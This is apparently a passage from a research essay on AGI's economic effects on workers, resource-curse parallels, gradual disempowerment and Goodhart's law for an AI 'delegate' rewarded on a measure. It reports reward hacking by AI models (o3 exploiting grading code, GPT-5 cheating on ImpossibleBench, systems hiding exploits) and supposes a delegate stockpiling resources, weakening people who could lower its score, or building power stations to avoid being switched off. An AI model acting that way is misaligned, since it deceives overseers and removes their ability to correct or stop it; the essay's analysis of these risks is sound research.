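Thompson expects even a superintelligent AI to keep needing human labour. His argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose the AI can use an hour of computer time either to earn $1 from engineering or to run machinery that sorts 100 kilograms of zinc. A person can sort 10 kilograms an hour but cannot do the engineering. Each hour she sorts zinc saves the AI six minutes of computer time, worth 10 cents, so the AI gains by hiring her for less than 10 cents an hour.

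Comparative advantage guarantees that such a bargain exists, but it sets no lower limit on the wage. If food and shelter cost $5 a day, she would have to work 50 hours a day to survive. If better software let the AI sort 1,000 kilograms in an hour, the most it would pay her would fall to 1 cent. An AI that taxed her instead of hiring her would have no reason to keep her alive, because her upkeep would cost more than everything she made.

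Working horses are a precedent for people whose work is no longer needed. The economic historian Gregory Clark points out that Britain had more than three million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after engines took over much of their work. Every horse could have kept its job at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed.

People also need land and energy, which machines can use too. If a hectare earns its owner $500 a year under wheat and $2,000 under solar panels that power a data centre, the owner will switch to panels. As owners switch, food becomes more expensive, so a worker can become poorer even if her wage stays the same. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that an AI could conflict with people over energy and computing power just because its goals differ from theirs, even if it isn't hostile. They think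 people will find work only as long as they are cheaper than machines, and expect that machines will eventually be cheaper.

Thompson has another answer, borrowed from the economist Ronald Coase, for an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance by polluting. People could pay the AI to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But they also have to be able to pay, and people whose work is worthless to the AI have little to offer except the land and materials they already own, which a much stronger AI could take.

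### Labour's share when machines can do the work

Economists have studied what happens to wages if developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work that people do. In the simplest model, which appears in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), output is

Y = A·F(K, L + M),

where A is the level of technology, K is capital, L is human labour and M is the number of machines that can replace workers. Because L and M are simply added together, an extra worker is worth exactly as much as an extra machine. As machines multiply, each one adds less, and wages fall. Industrial economies paid workers roughly 20 times what they needed to survive because labour was scarce. In this model labour stops being scarce.

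The effect of automation on wages depends on how much human work machines can do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into small tasks of differing complexity. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment and leaves too many workers for the remaining jobs.

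Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages but not about labour's share of income. He divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, perhaps including live performance and hospitality, which need not. He assumes that AGI can do both kinds and that computing power grows without limit. Machines then take on every kind of bottleneck work, because the economy could not keep growing if any of it depended only on a fixed number of people. People may still do bottleneck work alongside the machines, or keep some of the supplementary work.

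Nobody will pay a worker more than it would cost to replace her with computers, so in the long run her wage is at most

W = A·c,

where c is the computing power needed to do her work and A is now the value of what one unit of computing power can produce. If it takes $30 worth of computing to replace an hour of a nurse's work, she earns no more than $30 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. If H is the computing power needed to replace everybody's work and Q is the computing power the economy has, labour's share of output is at most

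H / (Q + H).

Labour's maximum share of output approaches zero as Q grows. When Q is 99 times H, it is 1 percent. Suppose a delegate with a stake in output can expand computing by 2 percent through a policy that leaves half of all workers unable to work. If output is 100, the extra computing adds 1.98 and the lost labour subtracts 0.5, so the delegate adopts the policy.

A tiny share of a huge economy could still be a good income. Restrepo argues that workers' total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. In an efficient market, they would stay in the AGI economy only if their work was worth at least as much there. But this argument covers only total wages, so some workers could still lose, and people who cannot work would receive no wages in either place. Restrepo also concedes that the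 argument fails if production needs other scarce things, such as land, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" in their published reply, *Discussion*. (This is Neil Thompson, not the economist who wrote about zinc.) They note that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, although machines already do much of today's work. They also question his assumption that workers receive the full market value of what they add, because the owners of AI companies might become powerful enough to prevent it. A delegate powerful enough to set its own terms could also keep workers from receiving that value.

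Another reply accepts most of Restrepo's model but denies that machines will be able to do everything. It takes its title from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that machines find many things hard that people find easy, such as handling objects. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy in which output is

Y = A·C^(1−β)·P^β,

where C is cognitive work, P is physical work and β is a number between 0 and 1. If people alone can do some essential physical task, labour's share stays at β however much computing power there is. With a β of 0.3, workers would keep 30 percent of an ever-growing output. A revenue stake would then give the delegate a strong reason to keep them healthy. It would do little for somebody who cannot do physical work, and the protection would end once robots could do the last essential task.

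### States that live on oil

In a 2025 series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AGI to oil. A government funded by oil, unlike one funded by income tax, can neglect schools and workers' health without losing much revenue. Drago and Laine expect the same of governments and companies that get their revenue from AI, and call the problem the "intelligence curse". Governments would still collect taxes, but mostly from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. These firms' need for customers wouldn't protect people much, because the firms could sell to each other.

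Some oil states have looked after their people well. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor around 1970, and between 1995 and 2014 both received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Oman began exporting oil in the 1960s and Equatorial Guinea produced little before the 1990s, but that head start hardly explains so large a gap.

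Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's welfare spending to its ruler's fear of being overthrown. When Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970, left-wing rebels held much of the south, and he used welfare to win people over. In data from many countries, they find that oil-rich governments spend more on welfare when a movement threatens to overthrow them. These rulers didn't need people's work but provided welfare to keep them from revolting.

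Political membership also affects how well people are looked after. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners, and they do most of the work. Citizens receive free health care and often comfortable government jobs, while many foreign labourers live in crowded dormitories and can be deported. If rulers looked after people in proportion to what they produced, we would expect foreign workers to be treated better than most citizens.

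The wider evidence on oil is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic than similar countries without oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that growing reliance on oil made them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the harm appears only from the late 1970s, after governments took over their oil industries and began to keep most of the profits.

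Lucie Gadenne's study of Brazilian municipalities tests the underlying claim about taxes more directly. She found that when a programme helped municipalities collect more tax, they used the money to improve their schools, but when they received more in grants, which they were equally free to spend, local infrastructure did not improve. This supports Drago and Laine's view that officials treat money from taxpayers differently, although the officials were answerable to voters in both cases.

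Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. It was already a stable democracy with an effective tax office when an oil company found the Ekofisk field in 1969. The government puts its oil income into a national investment fund and aims to spend only about 3 percent of the fund's value a year. It also still taxes wages and sales heavily. Norway is good evidence that strong institutions can survive a windfall. But oil never made Norwegian workers unnecessary, and they still staff the country's hospitals, police and army.

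### When elites need neither workers nor consent

Oman's rebels mattered because the sultan could not easily defeat them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) worries that AI could remove two reasons for looking after people, the need for their work and the fear of unrest. European elites accepted democracy and the welfare state partly because they feared riots and strikes. If robots did the factory work, a strike would stop very little, and AI surveillance could make a revolt much harder to organise. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the systems helped to suppress further protest.

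He argues that even feudal lords had closer ties to their people than such an elite would. A lord needed peasants to grow his food, a clerk to keep his accounts and a blacksmith to make his tools. A wealthy family with enough robots could do without all of them. Carvalho imagines a family that turns its car factory over to making household robots, which then grow its food and clean its house. The family no longer sells cars or pays wages, so there are no transactions to tax. Most of this activity would also be missing from GDP, so a delegate with a stake in revenue or output would be paid less while the elite lived as well as before.

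Carvalho also questions whether people would keep whatever comparative advantage they have. Suppose an AI system improves from beating half of human programmers to beating 85 percent. Students see this and decide not to learn programming, so the same system can beat 95 percent of the next generation without improving. Employers then have more reason to use it, which discourages still more students.

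Carvalho presents this as a worst case, which becomes less likely if powerful AI turns out to be cheap and many companies can supply it. But cheap AI would reduce the need for workers just as much. He proposes limiting how much of the economy one person or company can control, and choosing some legislators by lottery so that ordinary people with no ties to the AI industry hold some power directly.

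*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any elite wants that outcome. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well because they depend on people to work, buy, vote, fight and pass on ideas. Companies and governments that replace people with AI tend to outcompete those that don't, so this dependence could fade in many small steps, each of which looks sensible. Losing influence in one area would make it harder for people to defend themselves in another. For example, citizens whose taxes no longer fund the state would have less power to stop it from loosening the rules on AI companies. Even the owners and officials who seemed to be in charge could end up approving decisions they no longer understood.

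Critics of the paper reply that this is unlikely if everyone has a capable and loyal AI adviser. The advisers would warn people that they were losing control, and people could still respond with their votes and property. This is a strong reply for the early stages, but a warning doesn't solve a collective problem. A company that knows automation will weaken everyone's position may still automate, because otherwise it will lose its customers to a rival.

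### Repairs and who would enforce them

Designers could tie the stake to the incomes of the people most at risk. Median income and Singapore's indicator for low earners miss the very poorest people. A better measure is the average income of the poorest tenth of all citizens, with pensions and other transfers counted as income. A delegate with a stake in this figure gains by feeding a disabled man even if the man never works.

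Average income per citizen, including transfers, covers everyone but, like GDP, does not reflect who receives the money. Designers could instead average the logarithm of each citizen's income, as Jones and Klenow do with consumption. An extra unit of income then counts a hundred times as much for someone who has 10 as for someone who has 1,000. Either measure would need a rule to stop the delegate from removing poor people from the count.

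A reward tied to citizens' incomes gives the delegate no financial reason to share output it already controls. Suppose machines produce 1,000, people produce nothing and the delegate controls the machines. If its reward is 1 percent of citizens' incomes, giving them 100 earns it only 1, so it would do better to keep everything. The reward works only if somebody else controls the output and can withhold it from the delegate, or if the delegate is an AI system that developers have successfully trained to want higher incomes for citizens as a goal in itself. Such a system needs no payment, but citizens' protection then depends entirely on the training.

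The same is true of measured wellbeing, which gives pensioners and engineers equal weight but brings in no revenue and misses people who can't answer a survey. Machines could make wellbeing cheaper to improve by providing care that no government can afford now.

People could instead own a share of the machines. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Someone who cannot work would then receive the same dividend as everyone else. If 99 percent of a very large output goes to computing power as income, even a small share of that income could support everyone comfortably.

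Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982. For decades the state used a formula in its own law to set the amount. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor vetoed about half of the payment, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that he had the power to do so. Legislators have since set the amount each year. Alaskans can vote out a governor who cuts their dividend, but residents would not have that option under a delegate that nobody can remove.

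Robin Hanson has argued that AI systems would have their own reasons to respect human property. They would need contracts and property rights to deal with each other, and a system that robbed people would make its rivals fear for their own possessions. This could protect a shareholder who does no work. But legal systems have often protected one group's property while taking another's. For example, colonial governments seized indigenous people's land without making settlers doubt their own titles.

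Physical control would be harder to take away than a legal title. Carvalho wants democracies other than the United States to run their own AI systems, so that foreign companies cannot cut them off or escape their taxes. Citizens who controlled the power supply to a delegate's computers could similarly threaten to switch them off if the delegate stopped paying dividends. This would give the delegate a strong reason to build its own power stations, and people would have to stop it before it finished.

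## What hard optimisation does to an imperfect measure

Even a delegate that needs every resident, or holds a stake in everybody's income, can do harm by raising its chosen measure too far. Most of the candidate measures ordinarily rise when people's lives improve. But once a reward depends on the measure, the delegate looks for the easiest way to raise it, which may be something nobody was doing when people first noticed the link between the measure and better lives.

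The economist Charles Goodhart described an early case in 1975. Central banks in several countries had picked monetary measures with a stable relationship to inflation and made them targets. In most cases the relationship then broke down, as Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*.

### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

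The mildest form is regressional: choosing the option with the highest score partly selects for luck. Suppose a delegate tries many wellbeing programmes and expands those that seem to raise life satisfaction most. If the true effects and the survey errors both follow bell curves around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, a programme that appears to add 0.3 points adds about 0.15 on average. This happens with any inexact measure, but the top-scoring programme is still the best bet, and designers who know the size of the errors can adjust for them, in this example by paying for half the apparent gain.

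Extremal failure happens when a link holds across the range people have observed but fails outside it. GDP per head and welfare were closely correlated in Jones and Klenow's 13 countries, but none of those countries had a government that could make every adult work 80 hours a week. A delegate that could do this would push GDP to levels where the correlation is no guide to welfare. This can happen because people fitted too simple a rule to a relationship that bends outside that range, or because the world changes at some point, as it would if machines replaced the workers whose health used to keep up tax revenue. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider extremal failure harder to foresee than the regressional kind, because it may not appear when the measure is only weakly optimised.

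Causal failure happens when a delegate changes the measure without changing what it used to indicate. Where businesses do well, people earn more and pay more tax, so high revenue is a sign of prosperity. A delegate that doubles the number of tax inspectors also raises revenue, but no business does any better, so revenue becomes a poorer sign of prosperity. This can happen even if everybody is honest and understands the economy perfectly.

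The adversarial mechanism requires a second party with its own goals, such as the Chinese officials who reported factories that did not exist. When the reward itself prompts the behaviour, Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category and that the regressional kind is not what Goodhart's original law was about. The first objection is partly fair, since Manheim and Garrabrant accept that an adversary works through the other three mechanisms. But the category matters when choosing what to tie a stake to, because a delegate that searches for flaws in its measure will find ones that would almost never come up by accident.

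### When the measure leaves something out

Every candidate measure omits something that people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out what happens to those things when an AI system pursues such a measure as far as it can.

Suppose a woman divides ten hours a day between x hours of paid work and y hours of caring for her family. Her wellbeing is √x + √y, so the first hours of each add the most. The delegate is judged on output, √x, and can influence how she spends her time.

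| Hours of work | Hours of care | True value | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 2.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Up to five hours of work, the delegate and the woman want the same thing. After that, each extra hour harms her more than it helps her, while the measure keeps rising. By nine hours, her earlier gains are gone. The tenth hour raises the measure by only 0.16 and makes her life worse by 0.84. More than half of that loss comes in the final fifteen minutes, when the last of the care disappears.

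Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. People value L attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. If the system settles anywhere, it settles where every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If any care could still be cut, the system could score higher by cutting it slightly and putting the time into work, so it would not yet have settled.

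Their second theorem concerns how bad this gets. Under certain conditions, pursuing any incomplete objective for long enough takes people's welfare below any level one cares to name. It requires that:

- people always want more of each attribute, and each one uses up resources that the others need;
- going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad;
- at least one omitted attribute can fall very low;
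- the objective never changes, and the system pursues it to the limit.

One of the paper's examples suggests how much a longer list of measures would help. A content platform cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and the squares of the four can add up to no more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each at 5. If none of them can go below zero, a system that maximises only one ends with a total of 10. Including two raises the total to 14.1, and including three raises it to 17.3. A platform that began at 18 would therefore end up worse off if the list left out any of the four.

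The assumption about resources is weakest for things that support the measured activity. An exhausted worker makes mistakes, so a delegate paid on output would let her sleep as long as sleep raised her output, just as Olson's bandit forbids maiming. The theorem applies to things that don't raise her output, such as an evening with her children that doesn't help her work the next day.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds the second theorem less alarming than it sounds. It predicts disaster only if omitted attributes can fall far enough, and often they can't. Suppose the woman had spent one hour on work, one on care and wasted the other eight, giving her life a score of 2. A delegate that made her spend all ten hours on work and none on care would still raise her score to 3.16. The theorem also doesn't cover accounts of welfare that limit how bad things can get,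 although a measure can fail under those accounts too.

Neth replaces the theorem's conditions with one he calls Actual Balance. It holds if something the measure omits is above its minimum today and every possible world with that thing at its minimum is worse than the present one. Where it holds, pursuing the measure to the end leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Unpaid care very probably meets this condition when a delegate's stake is in GDP, since few people would accept any amount of extra output in exchange for a world where nobody looked after anybody without pay. But Neth's result is also about the end point, and neither he nor Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can say how long pursuing the measure keeps making people better off.

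Another weakness of revenue and output is that people mostly want them for what they can buy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that giving a means even a small value of its own can badly misdirect a system that maximises its average reward. Suppose a country can save up for a project worth 100 points to its people, and then needs 50 years to save up for the next, so that completing the projects is worth about 2 points a year on average. If the delegate's index also awards 5 points for every year in which the treasury is full, the delegate scores highest by never spending the money, and the people get nothing.

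### How large the gap can get

An omission is only one source of a gap between measure and goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat every source at once by writing

M = G + ξ,

where M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ is the gap. They imagine a large set of policies from which someone keeps only those with the highest M, and ask what happens to G as the selection gets stricter.

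The answer depends on the tails of ξ, meaning how quickly very large gaps become rare. Under a bell curve, they become rare so fast that a gap of ten standard deviations practically never occurs. Under a power law, doubling a gap's size divides its frequency by a fixed number, so enormous gaps occasionally occur.

| Goal | Gap | What stricter selection does to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Keeps raising it |
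| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Raises it, then has no further effect |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Raises it, then lowers it again |
| Power law | Power law | Helps if the goal has the heavier tail, but can harm it if the gap does |

In the third row, moderate selection favours policies whose true value is close to 1. But no policy's true value can exceed 1, so a score of 50 must come almost entirely from the gap. At that threshold, good and bad policies pass about equally often, so those that pass are on average no better than policies picked at random.

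El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit for heavy-tailed gaps. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of ρ, selecting a smaller share of policies than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

can do harm. A correlation of 0.9 supports picking roughly the top half. To pick the top 1 percent safely, the correlation has to be about 0.99995. On the same rule, the 0.98 correlation that Jones and Klenow found between countries would support choosing the top fifth, though the correlation across one government's policies could be much lower.

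These results assume that the gap has nothing to do with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. When both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the gap, the goal still rises without limit, and its average among policies that score above a high threshold m is about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the gap, and c is their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, four fifths of each extra point on the measure is a real gain in the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the goal keeps rising, even though the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top scorers falls to zero.

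They also study a heavy-tailed case in which the largest gaps come with the lowest true values. As the threshold rises, the average true value falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the tail is lighter, contrary to what one would expect from the earlier paper. With a tail exponent of 3, doubling the threshold cuts the average true value to a quarter, and with an exponent of 5 it cuts it to a sixteenth. Thin tails therefore offer no protection by themselves if the policies that inflate the score most also harm people most.

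### The tails of revenue, output and satisfaction

Nobody has measured these tails for any of the candidate objects, so what follows is partly guesswork.

GDP's errors probably have a heavy tail. In 2016 Ireland's statisticians reported that the economy had grown by 26 percent in 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved patents and other assets there. Ordinary Irish incomes rose much more slowly. The jump was many times the usual yearly change and required no fraud, and a delegate paid on GDP would have a strong incentive to arrange another.

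Revenue is harder to fake, but it can still diverge widely from flourishing, as it did in Equatorial Guinea. Its error as a measure of flourishing probably has a thin tail while most revenue comes from workers, and a heavier tail once revenue comes from something that could grow a hundredfold without them, such as machines.

Capping life satisfaction answers at 10 does not cap the gap between those answers and actual wellbeing. The measure looks safer because of the cap and because ordinary survey errors are small and mostly cancel out, but if someone with a terrible life answers 10, the gap is as large as her life is bad. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the general point that when a measure has no long upper tail, the upper tail of the gap is mostly the lower tail of the goal. The gap for life satisfaction plausibly has thin tails as long as nobody is trying to influence the answers, but may have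 heavy tails once somebody is.

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several measures could make them more robust by averaging out their errors. This works well when the errors are thin-tailed. When they are heavy-tailed, an extreme error in one of four equally weighted measures still moves the average by a quarter of its size, and there are four measures in which such an error could occur.

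### Systems trained on a score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) provides the classic laboratory evidence. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The researchers used one large reward model as a stand-in for people's true judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model to score highly on the smaller models. Its scores from the smaller models kept rising, while its score from the large model rose at first and then fell.

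When the language model wrote many answers and the researchers kept the one with the best score, the true score closely followed

d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and the whole gain has gone by the time d reaches 5. Larger reward models with more training data delayed the decline. The researchers advised caution in extrapolating these curves, because their models were too weak to manipulate the measure on purpose.

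Stronger systems have since begun to do something similar. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had exploited the scoring in about 30 percent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one task, which called for a fast program, it found the answer the grading code had already computed and returned it. On another set of tasks the rate was below 1 percent. METR thought this might be partly because o3 could see the scoring code only in the first set.

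Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini built a cleaner test the same year, called ImpossibleBench. They changed the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a system could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about three quarters of the time on one version. Some systems that learn to exploit their scoring also learn to hide this from the people checking them.

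The tasks in these experiments were short, and a computer could calculate their scores in minutes. A national index is slower to calculate and harder to manipulate, but these systems searched for the flaw in the score even though they had no stake in anything beyond the task.

### Caps and flattening payoffs

In the example of work and care, the best outcome is for the delegate to raise the woman's work from one hour to five and then stop. A cap on the reward produces this outcome if the designers set it at 2.24, the value of the measure at five hours. If they set it at 3, the delegate continues to nine hours, and the woman is no better off than she was at one hour.

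Caps also go out of date. Suppose new tools double what an hour of work contributes, both to the measure and to her life. The delegate now reaches the cap of 2.24 after an hour and a quarter and has no reason to continue, which leaves her at 5.2 when eight hours of work would have brought her to 7.1. A system that has the capped measure as its objective may also keep acting after it reaches the cap, because it can still make staying there more certain, for instance by stockpiling resources or weakening anyone who might lower the number.

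If the payoff flattens gradually, the designers don't have to choose a single stopping point. But flattening works only when the delegate also loses something for each extra hour. √x already flattens, and the delegate in the table still went to ten hours because it lost nothing by doing so. If 0.2 is deducted from its reward for each hour of work it brings about, it stops at 6.25 hours, where the woman's life scores 4.44, almost the best possible. If the designers then double the reward but not the deduction, it goes to ten hours again.

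Flattening therefore suits a paid delegate who has other things to do. It depends on keeping pay only weakly tied to the measure, as Holmström and Milgrom would advise when much of the work goes unmeasured. It does little for an AI system trained only to pursue the measure.

### Sufficient levels

O'Neill and colleagues would reward a society for having enough of several things, but not for having more. In the example, the designers could ask for four hours of work and four of care, and any result that met both standards would leave the woman close to her best outcome. But they would then have to measure care, which they left out of the stake because it was hard to measure.

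Thomas and Uminsky describe how English hospitals in the 2000s responded to a requirement to see emergency patients within four hours. Some cancelled planned operations to free staff for the emergency department, left patients waiting in ambulances outside, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. The hospitals reported that 90 percent of patients were seen in time, but only 69 percent of patients surveyed said they were.

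A minimum can also discourage good work above it. Soviet planners often raised a factory's target after a good year, so a sensible director delivered 105 percent of the plan but not 125. A delegate that expects its minimum to rise after good results has the same reason to hold back.

### Sampling from ordinary policies

The next remedy is to stop looking for the best policy. Thomas and Uminsky mention a 2016 proposal for a "quantilizer", which starts from a set of actions that people already consider reasonably safe, ranks them by the measure and picks one at random from the top portion.

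Suppose the set contains 1,000 policies that ordinary governments have tried, and the one that raises GDP most is disastrous in every other way. A maximiser always picks that policy, while a system that draws at random from the top 100 picks it 1 percent of the time. In general, if disasters make up a share p of the set and the system draws from the top share q, the chance of a disaster is at most p/q. Drawing at random this way helps mainly against extremal failure, because a typical member of the top tenth lies within the range that people have observed.

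Choosing at random from the top tenth of policies gives a lower average score on the measure than choosing the very best. The risk also builds up over repeated draws, and a government that made 100 of them would have a 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. The method is only as safe as the original set of policies, which for much of history would have included forced labour. Designers can build this rule into a system they train, but they cannot make a ruler who wants the money choose at random.

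### Secret and changing measures

A delegate can't aim at a measure it doesn't know. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, though it could make the systems worse at honest tasks, because programmers learn from tests. A secret index would have the same drawback, since the delegate could not tell which improvements people most wanted. The delegate would also have to trust whoever held the secret to pay, and residents could not check the calculation either. A clever delegate could probably work out the formula after a few years of payments.

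If a delegate cares only about its average pay, basing that pay on one of twenty published indicators, drawn by lot at the end of each year, gives it the same incentives as an equally weighted index of all twenty. The lottery therefore does not protect anything the list omits.

Changing the measure is more promising. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, people check the world at regular intervals and reward whichever attributes would help them most at that moment. In the example, they would reward work until the woman reached five hours, then reward care. Each step improves her life as long as the delegate wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with how often people check. If the delegate might destroy one thing for a negligible gain in another, the only safe choice in their model is to switch it off at once.

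Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a system that keeps everything outside its objective unchanged. That prevents the harm, but in the example it would forbid any increase in work, because each extra hour has to be taken from care.

Neth objects that people who could tell which attribute mattered most at each moment could already measure their own welfare and would hardly need a proxy. He prefers what he calls "chill optimization", in which people only have to notice whether life is getting better or worse, stop the delegate when it gets worse, and try another measure. They may stop too late, because some harms take decades to show. The method also requires the delegate to let people stop it.

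### Whether mild pressure is safe

Many people who work with targets would say that governments never optimise this hard. Mild pressure on a decent measure usually helps. China's air became much cleaner after pollution began to count towards promotion, despite the gauze in the monitors. In the countries Jones and Klenow studied, welfare grew faster than income over two decades in which most governments wanted growth. This is compatible with Neth's argument, since he claims only that pursuing a fixed measure eventually goes wrong.

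Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, reply that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand. They argue that the harmful case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation, and call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. Their claim about the breaking point is well supported, because weak optimisation may give no warning of an extremal failure. The mathematics does not establish that harm is the default, however. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the goal can keep rising forever in one family of cases and collapse in another, but not knowing which family a measure belongs to does not make collapse more likely.

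El-Mhamdi and Hoang's case for caution is stronger when the delegate is more capable than any past government. The good record of growth targets comes from officials who worked limited hours, faced courts and newspapers, and could think of only so many ways to raise a number. Under the same contract, a delegate that could compare a million policies would optimise the measure far harder. By their rule, it could safely choose the best of a million only if the measure's correlation with flourishing were within a trillionth of 1.

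## Raising a wellbeing index by changing who is counted

A delegate that compares many ways of raising life satisfaction will soon notice that it can raise the average by removing unhappy people from it. Suppose ninety people rate their lives at 7.5 and ten rate theirs at 3.0, so the mean is 7.05. If the ten leave, die or drop out of the survey, the mean rises to 7.5, though nobody is better off. Statisticians call this a composition effect because the average changes with the makeup of the group, even if nobody changes their answer.

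The delegate could also reach 7.5 by helping the ten until they were as satisfied as everyone else. That might take years of medical care and better housing, but the delegate would be paid the same as if it had deported them.

In general, if a share p of the population has a mean of d and the whole population has a mean of m, removing that share raises the mean by

p(m − d)/(1 − p).

In Britain, 4.9 percent of adults report low life satisfaction. If they average 3 and the country averages 7.5, leaving them out would raise the national average by about 0.23 points, slightly more than it has fallen since 2019.

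GDP per head has the same weakness, since it rises when people who produce little leave. Two delegates can both gain when one person moves between their towns. If one town averages 7.5 and the other averages 5, somebody who scores 6 raises both averages by moving from the first to the second.

### Averages and totals

A delegate paid on total life satisfaction would lose 30 points if the ten unhappy people left. But it would gain by adding people, no matter how unhappy they were.

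| | People | Mean | Total | Total above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 7.05 | 705 | 205 |
| The ten leave | 90 | 7.5 | 675 | 225 |
| The ten rise to 7.5 | 100 | 7.5 | 750 | 250 |
| Twenty more people join at 3.0 | 120 | 6.375 | 765 | 165 |

Adding twenty people at 3.0 raises the total by as much as making each of the original hundred 0.6 points happier. A delegate could add people by pressing women to have more children. Romania's government banned most abortions in 1966 because it wanted a larger population, and thousands of women died after illegal abortions.

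The mean gives the delegate the opposite incentive. If the twenty are refugees who would have rated their lives at 1 before they came, each has gained 2 points and no earlier resident has lost anything. The mean still falls from 7.05 to 6.375, so a delegate paid on it would turn them away.

The same choice divides utilitarians, who judge outcomes by how much wellbeing they contain. Some add up everybody's wellbeing and others take the average. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that adding it up favours an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller one whose lives are excellent, a result he called the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, a hundred million people at 0.1 have a larger total than a million people at 8.

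Averaging avoids that conclusion, but it implies that adding a person with a good life makes things worse if everyone else's life is slightly better. Philosophers who defend averaging usually count everyone who ever lives, so a person who dies still counts. A survey average covers only people who are there to answer, so a delegate can raise it by removing somebody.

A third approach subtracts a critical level, such as the level equal to death in the WELLBY calculations, from each person's score before adding up the scores. With the level at 5, as in the last column, adding people at 3.0 lowers the total, so the delegate no longer gains just by increasing the population. But it again gains when people below the level leave, by 20 points if the ten unhappy people go. Any level high enough to discourage the delegate from adding people at 3.0 also rewards it for removing them. The index therefore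 needs one rule for people who join the population and another for people who leave it.

### How a government could choose its respondents

A government can also change who is counted without moving anyone. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, argue that even an accurate national happiness index will stop reflecting how happy people are once raising it becomes official policy.

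Their government first decides who belongs to the population. It can leave out prisoners, who tend to be unhappy, and include tourists, who tend to be happy. Once the survey is under way, it can send reminders to non-respondents in pleasant districts but not to those in areas with high unemployment.

Suppose a wellbeing survey goes to 1,000 people, half of whom would give an average score of 8 and half an average of 6. If 60 percent of each half replies, the mean is 7. If reminders to the happier half raise its response rate to 80 percent, the mean rises to 7.14, even though every answer is honest.

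Once the answers are in, the government can discard very low ones as outliers, arguing that those respondents cannot have been serious. In the opening example, the ten unhappy people are three standard deviations below the mean. A rule that dropped every answer more than two and a half standard deviations from the mean would look like routine data cleaning and would remove all ten.

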